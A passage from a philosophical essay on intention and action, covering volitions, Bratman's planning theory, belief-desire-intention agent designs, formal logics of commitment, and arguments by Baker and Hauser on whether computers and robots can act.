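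Both cases count against Lumer's claim that a separate executive state would be superfluous. The hungry man's judgement favours neither side, so something else must send him left, and the smoker's judgement isn't controlling what he does. What moves each man might be an act of will, but it might also be a strong desire or a habit.

### Ryle's dilemma

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle objected to volitions partly because nobody ever reports one. People don't say that they performed five quick and easy volitions before lunch. If volitions were conscious acts, their defenders should be able to say how many they perform in reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. We also don't need to find volitions to tell whether somebody acted voluntarily. If a boy ties the wrong knot, we ask whether he had learned the right one and whether anything, such as numb fingers, prevented him from tying it.

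Ryle also thought it a mystery how a mental act could move a muscle, but this counts only against someone who thinks that volitions are not physical. His best-known objection is a dilemma that applies to physical and non-physical volitions alike:

1. An act is voluntary only if it results from a volition.
2. If a man can't help willing to pull a trigger, it is absurd to call his pulling of it voluntary.
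3. If his willing is voluntary, then by step 1 it must result from an earlier volition, which must result from a still earlier one, and so on without end.

Sellars, who defended volitions in the 1970s, held that they are not actions. On his view, a volition is a thought such as "I shall now raise my hand". Having the thought is not something a person does, so he can't do it voluntarily or involuntarily. Ryle had anticipated this reply, and said that if volitions can't be voluntary or involuntary, it seems they can't be virtuous or wicked either, which might be a problem for moralists who base praise and blame on them. But it need not be a problem for Sellars, who can blame a man for pulling a trigger and not for the thought that led to it.

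McCann accepts that volitions are voluntary actions but rejects step 1. Pulling a trigger is voluntary because it results from willing, but willing is voluntary by its own nature, just as salt makes soup salty but doesn't need more salt to be salty itself. A finger can twitch, so we need to explain how pulling a trigger differs from twitching. Nobody wills by accident, so willing doesn't need a similar explanation.

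This stops the regress, but it explains less than we might have hoped. We asked what makes an act voluntary, and the answer now depends on a kind of act that is simply voluntary. Rule-following also seemed to depend on an ability that does not consist in anything further, so this may be no more of a problem for McCann than for anyone else.

### Does the program assent?

Suppose the pensions office installs a new program that scores its two possible outputs, such as 0.9 for "stamp" and 0.1 for "pass", and carries out whichever scores higher. If settling on one option were enough for assent, this program would assent to stamping, and a coin-sorting machine would assent to dropping a coin into a particular chute. Aquinas considered a similar argument that sheep make choices because they eat one grass and refuse another. He answered that sheep make no choice, because their appetite naturally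 goes to one of the grasses, much as fire goes upwards.

The program's selection isn't Stoic assent either, because there is nothing for it to accept as true. We could read the score of 0.9 equally well as a claim that stamping is appropriate or as a prediction of what a human clerk would do.

An engineer could add the missing claim to the program. The program might write "I should stamp form 212" on a list of proposals, check the proposal against its rules, and copy it to a second list that controls the stamp. It would then have one state for considering a proposal and another for having adopted it. If assent is only a matter of structure, this program assents and stamps intentionally, as the clerk does. The program that goes straight from detecting a triangle to stamping is more like an animal, which the Stoics thought had impulses that didn't depend on assent. Searle would say that even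 the improved program assents to nothing, because its sentences have only the meaning we give them.

Assent also seems to require the ability to withhold it. If every proposal moved automatically from the first list to the second, the check would be pointless. The program can meet a simple version of this requirement by sending smudged forms to a supervisor, but then it suspends judgement only about whether there is a triangle. The clerk can also see a triangle clearly and still decline to stamp the form, for instance because he has found out what the stamp does.

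The code of the program with the two lists determines what it does, but on the Stoic account this wouldn't prevent it from giving or withholding assent. Chrysippus thought that earlier causes determine human assent too. On his view, what matters is whether the response comes from the agent's own nature. The engineers gave the program its nature, but people don't choose the character they start with either.

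Aquinas's account is stricter. To consent to stamping, the program would have to be able to see something good in not stamping. The clerk can, because he would get home earlier. A program whose only goal is an empty tray can't, though one that also had to keep complaints down might. Aquinas would probably still compare that program to a clock and say that any reasoning it showed was its makers'. On his account, the clerk intends to stamp and the program doesn't.

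Lumer's account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The list that controls the stamp has the executive function, but it would have the volitive function only if it summed up what the program wanted. Anscombe held that the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and a program that tries again after a paper jam shows this sign. But if the program wants only to stamp, its list doesn't combine different wishes as the clerk's intention does.

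If assent is a volition of Ginet's kind, the program must also be conscious to stamp a form on purpose, because a volition has to feel like something the agent is making happen. But by the two-hundredth form, the clerk is thinking about lunch and may not notice himself willing anything. He is still stamping on purpose, so an intentional action can't require a separate act of assent that the agent notices.

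Aquinas accounts better for the clerk's inattention. He says that reason consents to an act when it moves a person to do it, but also when it "fails to dissent". The clerk consents to stamping form 212 because he could object and doesn't. An arrow can't object to its flight, so it doesn't consent to it. On this account, assent need not be a conscious event, and whether the program assents depends again on whether it can withhold assent. Perhaps only a conscious being can object to anything, but this would need a separate argument.

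Once his colleague has told him what the stamp does, the clerk can object to the refusals too. If consenting only means failing to dissent, he now consents to refusing people their pensions if he goes on stamping. But Aquinas also says that, strictly speaking, people consent only to means, and the clerk isn't refusing pensions as a means to anything. On this stricter view, he has accepted the stamping but accepts the refusals only in the sense that he puts up with them. Criminal courts face a similar question when they decide whether someone who foresaw a death and carried on also willed it.

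## Intention as commitment to a plan

On Sunday evening, the clerk decides to clear his tray by Friday and goes to bed. He still intends to clear it while he is asleep, although he isn't stamping, willing or thinking about anything. Anscombe and the early Davidson began with intentional action and left cases like this for later. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) began with these cases and argued that we understand intention best by looking at plans for the future and what they do for the people who make them.

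People have limited time to think, so they can't keep working out what would be best. They settle some questions in advance and build on the answers. Bratman, in *Moore on Intention and Volition*, gives the example of his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. It has four effects:

1. It makes him reason about means. He has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport.
2. It rules out conflicting options, together with his other plans. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he is meeting an old friend then, so he only compares the cab with the bus.
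3. It controls what he does. If he has settled on a cab at six and misses the first one, he tries to get another.
4. It resists reconsideration. He can change his mind, but if he kept reopening the question, the plan would be no use for coordinating anything.

For Bratman, an intention plays this role and a desire does not. A person can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. He would be irrational if he intended to do both. It should be possible for a person to carry out all his plans together in a world where his beliefs are true.

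It is less clear why anyone should stick to a plan. If deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, he could make a foolish act sensible by deciding on it. Bratman denied that intentions add reasons in this way, and at first defended the habit of sticking to plans by its long-run benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention raises a dilemma for this defence. If the benefits of the habit count in favour of each act that follows from it, deciding on a foolish act again gives a person a reason to do it. If they don't, people have good reason to keep up a habit that sometimes makes them act irrationally.

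### Two targets and one hit

Bratman rejects the Simple View, the seemingly obvious claim that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally. He imagines being good at a video game in which he steers a missile into a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but if he hits the target through skill, he hits it intentionally. He then imagines playing two such games at once, one with each hand, and knowing that they are linked. Hitting either target earns a reward, but if both are about to be hit, the machines shut down. He still tries to hit each target, because this improves his chance of the reward, and he hits target 1.

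1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. On the Simple View, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that too.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, so it was irrational to have both intentions.
5. But his strategy was perfectly reasonable.

Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally, though he didn't intend to hit either target. Each target separately guides one of the player's hands, and he stops because he sees that he has hit target 1. A critic might reply that all he did intentionally was hit one of the two, but that description fits a different case, in which he fires a single shot at a pair of targets standing close together.

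Bratman suggests that the player intends only to try to hit each target. This faces the complaint about Davidson's carbon copier, because a player who missed both targets would have done everything he intended. Bratman later added that the player has a "guiding desire" to hit each target, and Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that are very like intentions. One could instead say that the player does intend to hit each target, and that the demand for consistency can give way when there is a good reason to try for both. This seems at least as natural as Bratman's answer, so the strength of the case against the Simple View depends on the strength of the demand for consistency.

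Bratman's other counterexample doesn't depend on linked games. If you park in a tight space, knowing that you will scratch my car, you scratch it intentionally, but you need not intend to scratch it. If you missed my car, he says, you wouldn't come back with sandpaper to scratch it. *Contrastive Intentions* makes a similar point about Ben, who foresees that he will kill a family. He doesn't have to work out how to kill them, and he can choose options that would leave them alive. The clerk who has learned what his stamp does is in the same position with the refusals, which he foresees but need not intend.

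### Neither a belief nor an act of will

Bratman used the forgetful cyclist to argue that a person can intend to do something without believing that he will do it. His plans need only be consistent with his beliefs. If the cyclist were sure that he would ride past the bookshop without stopping, he could perhaps still intend to stop, but he would be irrational.

The linked games also show why an intention isn't a volition. Someone who thinks every intentional action involves an act of will can say that the player wills to hit target 1 and wills to hit target 2. The player can reasonably will both, because a volition only has to start the present action. But an intention also has to fit with his other plans, so he can't reasonably intend both.

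Grice combined the two accounts by treating an intention as willing an action and believing that one will do it as a result. The cyclist is a counterexample to this as well. Bratman rejects weakening the required belief so that a person only has to think he is more likely than not to succeed, because he thinks intentions have to be capable of combining into larger plans. Suppose the clerk gives himself a 60 per cent chance of clearing his tray and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of finishing his report. Under the weaker requirement, he could rationally intend each but not both together, because his chance of doing both is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

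Something must still connect a plan to the muscles. Bratman accepts that there may be inner representations that start and correct each movement, but he denies that these have to be intentions. He compares them to visual representations. The visual system represents a straight stick in water as bent, but someone who knows about refraction doesn't believe that it is.

Bratman also allows that an agent can act for a purpose without having a plan. Cats probably act on desires and beliefs without planning, and a person who catches a ball thrown to him unexpectedly acts voluntarily, but perhaps without any intention. A machine that lacked intentions in Bratman's sense might therefore still act for a purpose.

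### One cycle of a planning program

Bratman's theory appealed to computer scientists because programs also have limited time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. Programs of this kind are known as belief-desire-intention programs. Suppose the pensions office installs one. It has adopted a plan to empty the tray by five o'clock, and it has also agreed to lend its spare stamp to another office for the day. At noon, it might go through the following cycle:

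1. It updates its beliefs. A sensor reports that the stamp is running out of ink.
2. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in the existing plan. It proposes ordering an ink pad or switching to the spare stamp.
3. An opportunity analyser proposes options that don't serve any existing plan. Here it picks up a message asking the program to scan the archive that afternoon.
4. A filter removes the options that conflict with existing plans. The spare stamp is on loan and scanning would take all afternoon, so only the ink pad is left.
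5. An override mechanism checks whether any of the rejected options deserves a second look. If the message is marked urgent, the program has to weigh scanning the archive against emptying the tray.
6. The program deliberates about the remaining options in light of its beliefs and desires, and adds the result to its plans as a new intention.
7. It carries out whatever step is due and starts again.

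The filter has to take less computation than deliberation, since its purpose is to save deliberation. The override also needs careful tuning. If it is too sensitive, the program will keep reconsidering its plans, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the program will go on stamping during a fire. According to *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005), an early program of this type, the Procedural Reasoning System, was first used to find faults on the Space Shuttle.

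### A persistent goal, symbol by symbol

In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to state in logic what commitment is. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. They defined intention in terms of a persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a paper that shares its title with Creel's thesis, write as follows:

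```
(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (CHOOSE x (LATER p))
             ∧ (BEL x ¬p)
             ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                       ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))]
```

Here x is the agent and p is what it wants to bring about, such as an empty tray. The sign ≡ means "is defined as", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always".

- (CHOOSE x (LATER p)) means that x has chosen that p, which is false now, should become true later.
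- (BEL x ¬p) means that x believes p is false now.
- The BEFORE clause means that x won't give up this goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

```
(INTEND1 x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))
```

(HAPPENS a) means that a happens next. The question mark turns the statement before it into a test that passes if the statement is true, and the semicolon means "followed by". DONE means that x has just done the whole sequence. So x intends a if x has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that x was about to do it.

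The clause about belief excludes accidents. Suppose the clerk intends to stamp form 212, but as he reaches for his tea he knocks the stamp onto it. The form is now stamped, but he hasn't carried out his intention, because he didn't believe he was about to stamp anything.

A definition built on commitment therefore also requires belief. Someone can carry out an intention only if, when the time comes, he believes he is about to do what he intended. He doesn't need that belief earlier, so the clerk can intend on Sunday to clear his tray without believing that he will, and the forgetful cyclist can have an intention too. The carbon copier is still a problem. Under this definition, if he makes all ten copies while doubting that he will, he has not carried out an intention to make ten copies.

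The logician Munindar Singh found other problems. Suppose the clerk intends to bring down the stamp, but not on any particular form. When he has just done this on purpose, he believes he has done it. But a persistent goal requires him to believe that what he is aiming at is not yet true, so he can't intend to bring the stamp down again straight away. Cohen and Levesque proved that an agent's persistent goals eventually come true under certain conditions, but Singh pointed out that these conditions don't require the agent to do anything to achieve those goals.

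Creel and colleagues solve the first problem by linking each action to an outcome. A lumberjack can intend one chop after another because each is meant to make a deeper cut. They also distinguish weak from strong intentions. A weak intention is a commitment to doing something with a certain outcome. A strong intention adds the belief that one is about to do it and that it will have that outcome. The sleeping clerk has a weak intention. The carbon copier can have a weak intention but not a strong one, which seems a fair description of him.

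A persistent goal can also be too hard to drop. If the office abolishes pension forms, the clerk must keep aiming to stamp the ones in his tray, because he still can. Cohen and Levesque therefore allowed goals that an agent can also drop under other specified conditions. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) followed Bratman more closely and made intention a basic notion alongside belief and goals. In their logic, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. The filling hurts in every future she believes possible, but the futures she aims at can include one in which it doesn't.

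### Would the outcome have been enough?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would remove its reason for acting, so that some alternative would be at least as good as what it chose. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car.

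Suppose Bob values the money at 10, the garage at 4 and the car at 1. Lighting the fire is then worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing is worth 0. We can ask what doing nothing would be worth if certain things happened anyway.

| What happens anyway | Value of doing nothing | At least 5? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 10 | Yes |
| The garage burns down, with the usual results | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | Yes |
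| Alice's car is destroyed | −1 | No |
| The insurer pays and the car is destroyed | 10 − 1 = 9 | Yes |

Bob intends to get the money, and he intends the garage to burn as a means to it. He doesn't intend to destroy the car. The last row passes the test, but only because of the money, so Ward and colleagues count only sets of outcomes from which nothing can be left out. The general condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π]

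where π is the agent's chosen policy, π′ is an alternative, U is the value to the agent, E is the average over what might happen, and Y is the smallest set of outcomes that makes the inequality true. They also let the agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. A program that recommends videos doesn't intend the viewing time it gains when a user falls asleep with the app on, because it could do nothing about that.

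Using sets of outcomes allows for people who act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. She would still give if she were guaranteed any one benefit either way, since keeping her money would then be worth only 4, but she would keep it if she were guaranteed any two, since that would be worth 8. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three.

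The definition gives a stranger result if Bob enjoys the side effect. Suppose destroying the car is worth +6 to him. With a garage worth 4, the fire is worth 12, so a guaranteed payment of 10 is no longer enough, and he intends to destroy the car. With a garage worth 7, the fire is worth 9, the payment is enough, and he doesn't. The two cases do differ, because he would burn only the cheaper garage if destroying the car were his sole reward. But it is doubtful whether what Bob intends should depend on the price of his garage.

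The definition also gives a different result from Bratman's theory for the linked video games. In circumstances where the player hits either target, he intended to hit that target. The definition doesn't require that an agent be able to achieve all its intended outcomes together.

The table about Bob relies on knowing his values and his picture of the world. These are hard to find out for a machine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which says that an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. The two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its policy only to do strictly better. Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to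 the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route, so it had intended to get the coin.

### A lookup table, a thermostat and a planner

Suppose the office has three machines. One stamps forms by looking up each scan in a table that has "stamp" or "pass" beside every possible scan. A thermostat turns on the heating when its reading falls below 20 degrees. The third is the planning program, which looks for another way to empty the tray when its stamp jams. If we let a machine's records count as beliefs, they compare as follows:

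| | Bratman's four roles | Cohen and Levesque's intention | Ward's test, using the machine's own values and model | Ward's test, using behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Controls conduct only | No | No | Depends on what a policy is |
| Thermostat | Controls conduct only | At most a persistent goal | No | Depends on what a policy is |
| Planner | All four | Yes, if it records what it is about to do | Yes, if it compares the value of outcomes | Yes |

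The lookup table has no goal that lasts from one form to the next. The thermostat has roughly a persistent goal, because when its reading shows that the room is cold, it keeps heating until the reading changes. But it has no record of what it is about to do, so it has nothing that meets the definition of an intention. It also never considers another way of warming the room, and it has no other plans that its heating could conflict with.

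In the last column, whether the simpler machines pass depends on what we count as a policy. When the sun warms the room, the thermostat stops heating, so its output changes but its rule, "heat below 20 degrees", does not. It passes the test if we count its output as its policy, but fails if we count its rule. Counting the output also means that a lookup table passes if it has "pass" beside every form that already has a stamp. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could apply to a very broad range of systems. When they test a language model, they treat a change in the meaning of its output as a change of policy.

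A better test of the thermostat would use a guarantee about the future. If a stove is certain to warm the room within the hour, the thermostat will still run the heating, because it responds only to the present temperature. A planner that learned about the stove could leave the heating off.

### Is playing the role enough?

One objection is that these definitions describe only an intention's outward effects. An enormous lookup table could have an entry for every possible history of a working day, each copied from what the planner would do. It would order ink at the right moment and switch stamps after a jam. Its outputs would always match the planner's, even though it has no plans.

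This is a good objection to a purely behavioural definition, but Bratman's isn't purely behavioural. His view is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects, including effects on other mental states. In the planner, a single stored goal drives the search for means, filters options and keeps the program going after a jam, so deleting that goal changes all of this. Nothing in the enormous table does all this, so an engineer would have to rewrite the entries one by one to make the same change.

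Searle would deny that even the planner has intentions. The functionalist can ask what the clerk's intention has beyond its role. It can't be a feeling, because the clerk has the intention while he is asleep. Nor can it be an understanding of how the intention works, because the clerk doesn't know how his brain keeps his plans consistent, just as the planner doesn't understand the code that filters its options. Creel quotes McCarthy's view that it is legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". If we say the planner intends to empty the tray, we can infer that it will look for other means after a jam and turn down work that would interfere, and we would infer the same about the clerk.

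Searle can still say that the clerk's intention has intrinsic intentionality and the planner's goal has only derived intentionality. Bratman's theory doesn't answer this objection, because it explains intentions by their relations to beliefs and desires and assumes the agent has both. Cohen and Levesque likewise start from BEL and CHOOSE without saying what a machine must be like to believe or choose anything. If the planner's records are beliefs and desires, its stored goal is an intention by nearly every test in this section. But a theory of planning doesn't settle whether they are, because that is a question about intentionality.

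## Two arguments about whether a computer can act

Baker (1981) and Hauser (1994) ask whether computers can act, and both try to answer without first settling whether a program's records are beliefs and desires. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker grants for the sake of argument that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, but still denies that they can act. In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser starts from the difference between a robot raising its arm and someone lifting the arm for it, and concludes that robots do act.

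### The millionaire on the sheep farm

Baker argues from three premises:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

If these premises are true, machines are not agents. Baker treats premise 1 as a definition. She adopts Castañeda's view that to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" endorsingly, but adds that the person need not put the thought into words.

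Premise 2 depends on what is special about "I". Baker imagines that kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, on the head and leave him in Vermont. He remembers nothing of his life and finds work on a sheep farm. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he doesn't believe that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. He now believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is poor.

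Johnson can have either belief without the other, although both are about the same man. The same is true of any name or description that replaces "I", which is what Baker means by calling the first-person perspective irreducible. For example, Oedipus orders a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he himself is the killer.

Intentions require this perspective, in her view, because someone who intends to go home must think of himself as the one going home, and not just of a person who happens to be him. Even if Jake intends for Dan to go home, part of what he intends is to do something about it himself, such as telling Dan to leave. Intentions also depend on first-person beliefs. When Woodrow Wilson intended to make the world safe for democracy, he must have believed that he could influence other countries, and he can't have thought that his own future was fixed regardless of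 what he intended.

For premise 3, it obviously isn't enough to point out that a computer can print the word "I". A bottle of poison can have a label reading "Don't drink me". Baker doesn't offer a test for a real first-person perspective, and she thinks nobody could state one in purely third-person terms. She argues instead that no program could produce it:

1. A program applies rules to items of information. To produce a first-person perspective, it would need rules that lead from third-person information to thoughts about "I".
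2. Even people have no such rules. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads, and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, and he still didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer.
3. When people do reach a new belief about themselves, they rely on first-person beliefs they already have. Without any, Oedipus could never have found out who he was.

Baker argues that better hardware won't succeed where programming fails, because people and computers can make different mistakes. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Baker then imagines a computer, Q, which answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q never confuses the two when the answer calls for a name, but whenever the answer calls for "I", it replies as if it were R. Baker concludes that, for a computer, "I" is one more name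 that it can attach to the wrong thing. She thinks we don't need a special way of describing what a computer registers about itself, just as we don't need to distinguish a refrigerator that defrosts itself from one that defrosts a refrigerator which happens to be itself.

Baker concludes from this that computers can't lie, because lying involves an intention to deceive, and that they can't try to avoid mistakes, ask questions or make promises.

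### Do intentions need an "I"?

Even if we accept premise 1 as a definition, Baker's conclusion that machines "cannot engage in intentional behavior of any kind" doesn't follow. She says that dogs do things intentionally in one sense, although they can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. So something can behave intentionally without being an agent by her definition, and machines might do so in the way that dogs do.

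In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) points out that the claim that computers *can't* act is stronger than the claim that they don't, and he rebuilds the argument for the stronger claim. An original agent, one whose agency doesn't merely come from its designer, must be able to form intentions. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, which requires awareness of one's thoughts as one's own, which requires self-consciousness. But a machine, by its nature, is something that people design and program, so it only transforms separate items of input according to rules. Nothing that works only in this way is self-conscious, so no machine could be an original agent.

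Berkich replies that forming an intention doesn't require an irreducible first-person perspective. He doesn't claim that robots are conscious, which he thinks would be daft at this point. On Davidson's causal account, a person who flips a switch to light a room must want to light the room and believe that he will do so by flipping the switch. Berkich argues that this need not be the belief "I will light the room by flipping the switch". It could simply be a belief that is in fact about the person who has it. A system needs to represent itself to have such a belief, but it doesn't need to be self-conscious.

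He adds that Baker's requirement is too demanding even for people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would be caught if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" endorsingly before climbing it. This isn't very convincing, since Baker describes intending as a dispositional state, and the caveman could be disposed to think this without stopping to think it.

Berkich's point about Davidson is better, but the case of J. Johnson raises a problem for it. Suppose Johnson, on the farm, reads that J. Johnson could recover his fortune by signing a paper at a certain bank, and would like J. Johnson to have it. He wants the fortune recovered, and his belief about what would recover it is in fact about himself. Yet he stays on the farm because he doesn't know that he is the one who has to sign. So a belief that is in fact about oneself doesn't always lead to action, and something has to connect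 it to the right body.

Baker thinks "I" makes this connection. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) that other things could make it. In their example, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table. So François ducks. Baker's side would say that this explanation must also include his belief "I am François".

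Cappelen and Dever ask us to imagine a god who moves people's bodies to suit their beliefs and desires. A helpful god would send François under the table as soon as François believed that François was in danger. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François." People may work as the less helpful god would have them work, but they could have worked the other way, and François would still be acting for his reasons.

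Cappelen and Dever make the point without theology, using a robot called Robbie. Its builders give it cameras and a satellite signal, from which it makes a map of the world centred on the middle of the earth. Robbie is one of many objects on the map, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, its program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between them, and moves the book. So far, they say, Robbie plausibly isn't acting, because it only carries out commands. They then give it a set of target maps, and it starts changing the world to match them on its own. Robbie still doesn't know which object on the map it is, but they can't see what more it would need in order to act.

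They think their opponents confuse being related to something in the right way with representing it. A baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that a certain rate of change in its apparent height stays constant, but he doesn't need any beliefs about rates of change. Likewise, an agent's thoughts have to move the agent's own body, but the agent doesn't have to think of that body as "mine".

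Opponents of Cappelen and Dever reply with cases in which two people seem to agree about everything and yet act differently. In one, David's trousers catch fire, and he and Susan, who is nearby, both believe that David's trousers are on fire. David drops and rolls, while Susan runs for the extinguisher. The philosopher Stephan Torre thinks that only a difference in their beliefs can explain this. Cappelen and Dever answer that even if explaining David's action did require a first-person thought, that would not show that every possible action requires one. They have also suggested that each agent acts on whichever of its intentions match something it can do. For example, David can roll David on the ground simply by rolling, which Susan can't do.

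This seems right, so premise 2 is too strong. But Robbie's case also shows why a first-person perspective is useful. If an engineer moved the label "R" to another robot on the map, Robbie would steer its arms by that robot's position and keep missing the book. Unlike J. Johnson, who can find out who he is, Robbie couldn't discover the mistake by realising "that one isn't me". The program in the pensions office needs even less self-knowledge than Robbie, because its stamp is fixed over the tray and its command can't lower any other stamp.

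### Could a program have a first-person perspective?

Berkich also attacks premise 3. He thinks Baker pictures every machine as a clockwork toy car whose route depends on a notched disk that someone cut in advance. Modern machines can take in information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or run programs that evolved by mutation and selection instead of being written by a programmer. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared routes by their slopes and obstacles. Berkich regards this as the crudest sort of intention, provided that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

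This reply shows that a programmer needn't supply all of a machine's information, but Baker could accept that. A camera also records third-person information, and learning from it still follows rules. If no rule leads from such information to "I", it doesn't matter where the information came from.

A better reply starts from Baker's own remark that people reach new beliefs about themselves only with the help of older ones. If so, nobody can have inferred their first such belief from third-person facts. Children must acquire the first-person perspective some other way, and Berkich notes that Baker never explains how. The lack of a rule for inferring that perspective therefore doesn't show that machines can't have it, because engineers can build things into a machine that it doesn't have to infer. Computer Q is also weak evidence. It shows that a computer could misuse "I", but small children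 who call themselves "you" have the same trouble, and we don't conclude that they can't tell their own hunger from anyone else's.

A warehouse robot, Robot 7, could be built to head for its charger whenever its battery gauge reads low. If a clerical error made its database list Robot 7 as fully charged, the robot would still go to recharge when its gauge read low. To describe this properly, we seem to need to distinguish what the robot registers about Robot 7 from what it registers about itself, a distinction Baker says we never need for computers. She could answer that "the gauge reads low" describes the second state without the word "itself". She could also say that the robot has no thought remotely like Johnson's discovery that he is a millionaire, which is surely true, but the same could be said of a hungry dog.

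Berkich reports that Baker later took this view of dogs. She distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and other animals have, from a robust one, which requires a concept of oneself and which only persons have. If a dog wants its bone and remembers where it buried it, it digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view because it is at the centre of its own world, and it doesn't need to think about itself to do so. Baker linked the rudimentary perspective to minimal agency, and reserved rational and moral agency for beings that can reflect on what they do.

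If minimal agents can have simple intentions, Baker's 1981 argument shows at most that computers don't have reflective ones. A robot might then have a rudimentary perspective, unless even a dog's point of view depends on having experiences. Baker also came to think that being an artefact isn't in itself a defect. People have a concept of themselves, but they hardly seem to use it in some routine actions, such as stamping forms while thinking about lunch.

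### What is left when the arm goes up?

Wittgenstein asked what more there is to my raising my arm than the arm's going up. Searle's answer is an intention that causes the movement. McDowell (2011) illustrates this with a woman at a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. Searle calls her intention a prior intention, and its object is the whole action of crossing the street. When the light changes, the prior intention produces what he calls intentions in action, whose objects are only the limb movements she needs to make. Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, says that this distinction solved several difficulties for earlier causal theories but left unclear how the two kinds of intention connect.

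Hauser uses robots to turn Searle's answer against his views about computers:

1. According to Searle, the difference between my raising my arm and its merely going up is that my intention causes the movement when I raise it.
2. According to Searle, robots have no intentions.
3. There should therefore be no difference between a robot's raising its arm and the arm's merely going up.
4. But there is a difference. A technician can lift the robot's arm to check its alignment, as a doctor might lift mine, and a short circuit can make the arm jerk upwards, as a seizure might make mine. Neither is a case of the robot raising its arm.

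Either robots have intentions, then, or intention isn't what separates action from movement. Hauser thinks that robots act in either case.

Some of Wittgenstein's readers would object to the argument from the outset. The British Wittgenstein Society's *Wittgenstein & ‘Friends’ on Action and the Will*, an account of a lecture, says it is absurd to ask how my raising my arm is related to my arm's rising. But even if the question has no answer, we can tell a working robot from one with a short circuit, and Searle has to address the difference.

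Searle could say that action is a broader notion than intention. Hauser agrees, since the wind can uproot a tree, and this is more than the tree's coming up, even though the wind has no intention. In *Actions and Movements*, Israel, Perry and Tutiya (1991) gave an account of action meant to cover robots as well as people. They defined actions by the movements an agent makes and the circumstances in which it makes them, leaving its thinking aside. Searle could accept all this and say that intention distinguishes actions from movements only in humans.

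Hauser's observation may show little, because the same distinctions apply to a heart. A heart can beat by itself, a surgeon can squeeze it by hand, and an electric shock can make it contract, but a heartbeat isn't anybody's action. The robot that raises its arm may likewise be only a mechanism working without interference. Hauser therefore needs to show that robots act in a fuller sense, and he tries to do this with Searle's own notion of acting under an aspect.

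### Sending signals east

An aspect is like one of Davidson's descriptions, except that it needn't be in words. A dog can act under the aspect of fetching a ball but not under the aspect of tearing up the flower bed, even if the two are one event. Hauser describes a robot that raises its arm to flip a switch and turn on a light, which happens to alert a prowler. The robot aims to turn on the light but not to alert anyone, and the same might be true of a person who did this.

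Hauser's other example is his home computer, which ran the operating system DOS. When he gave the print command, DOS initialised his printer, which stood east of the computer, so in his house initialising the printer was the same event as sending electric signals east. Hauser says that DOS did this under the aspect of initialising the printer, because that is what its program was for. If he had moved the printer to the west, DOS would still have initialised it. He adds that which program the computer is running depends on the state of the machine, so this isn't just a way of looking at the computer.

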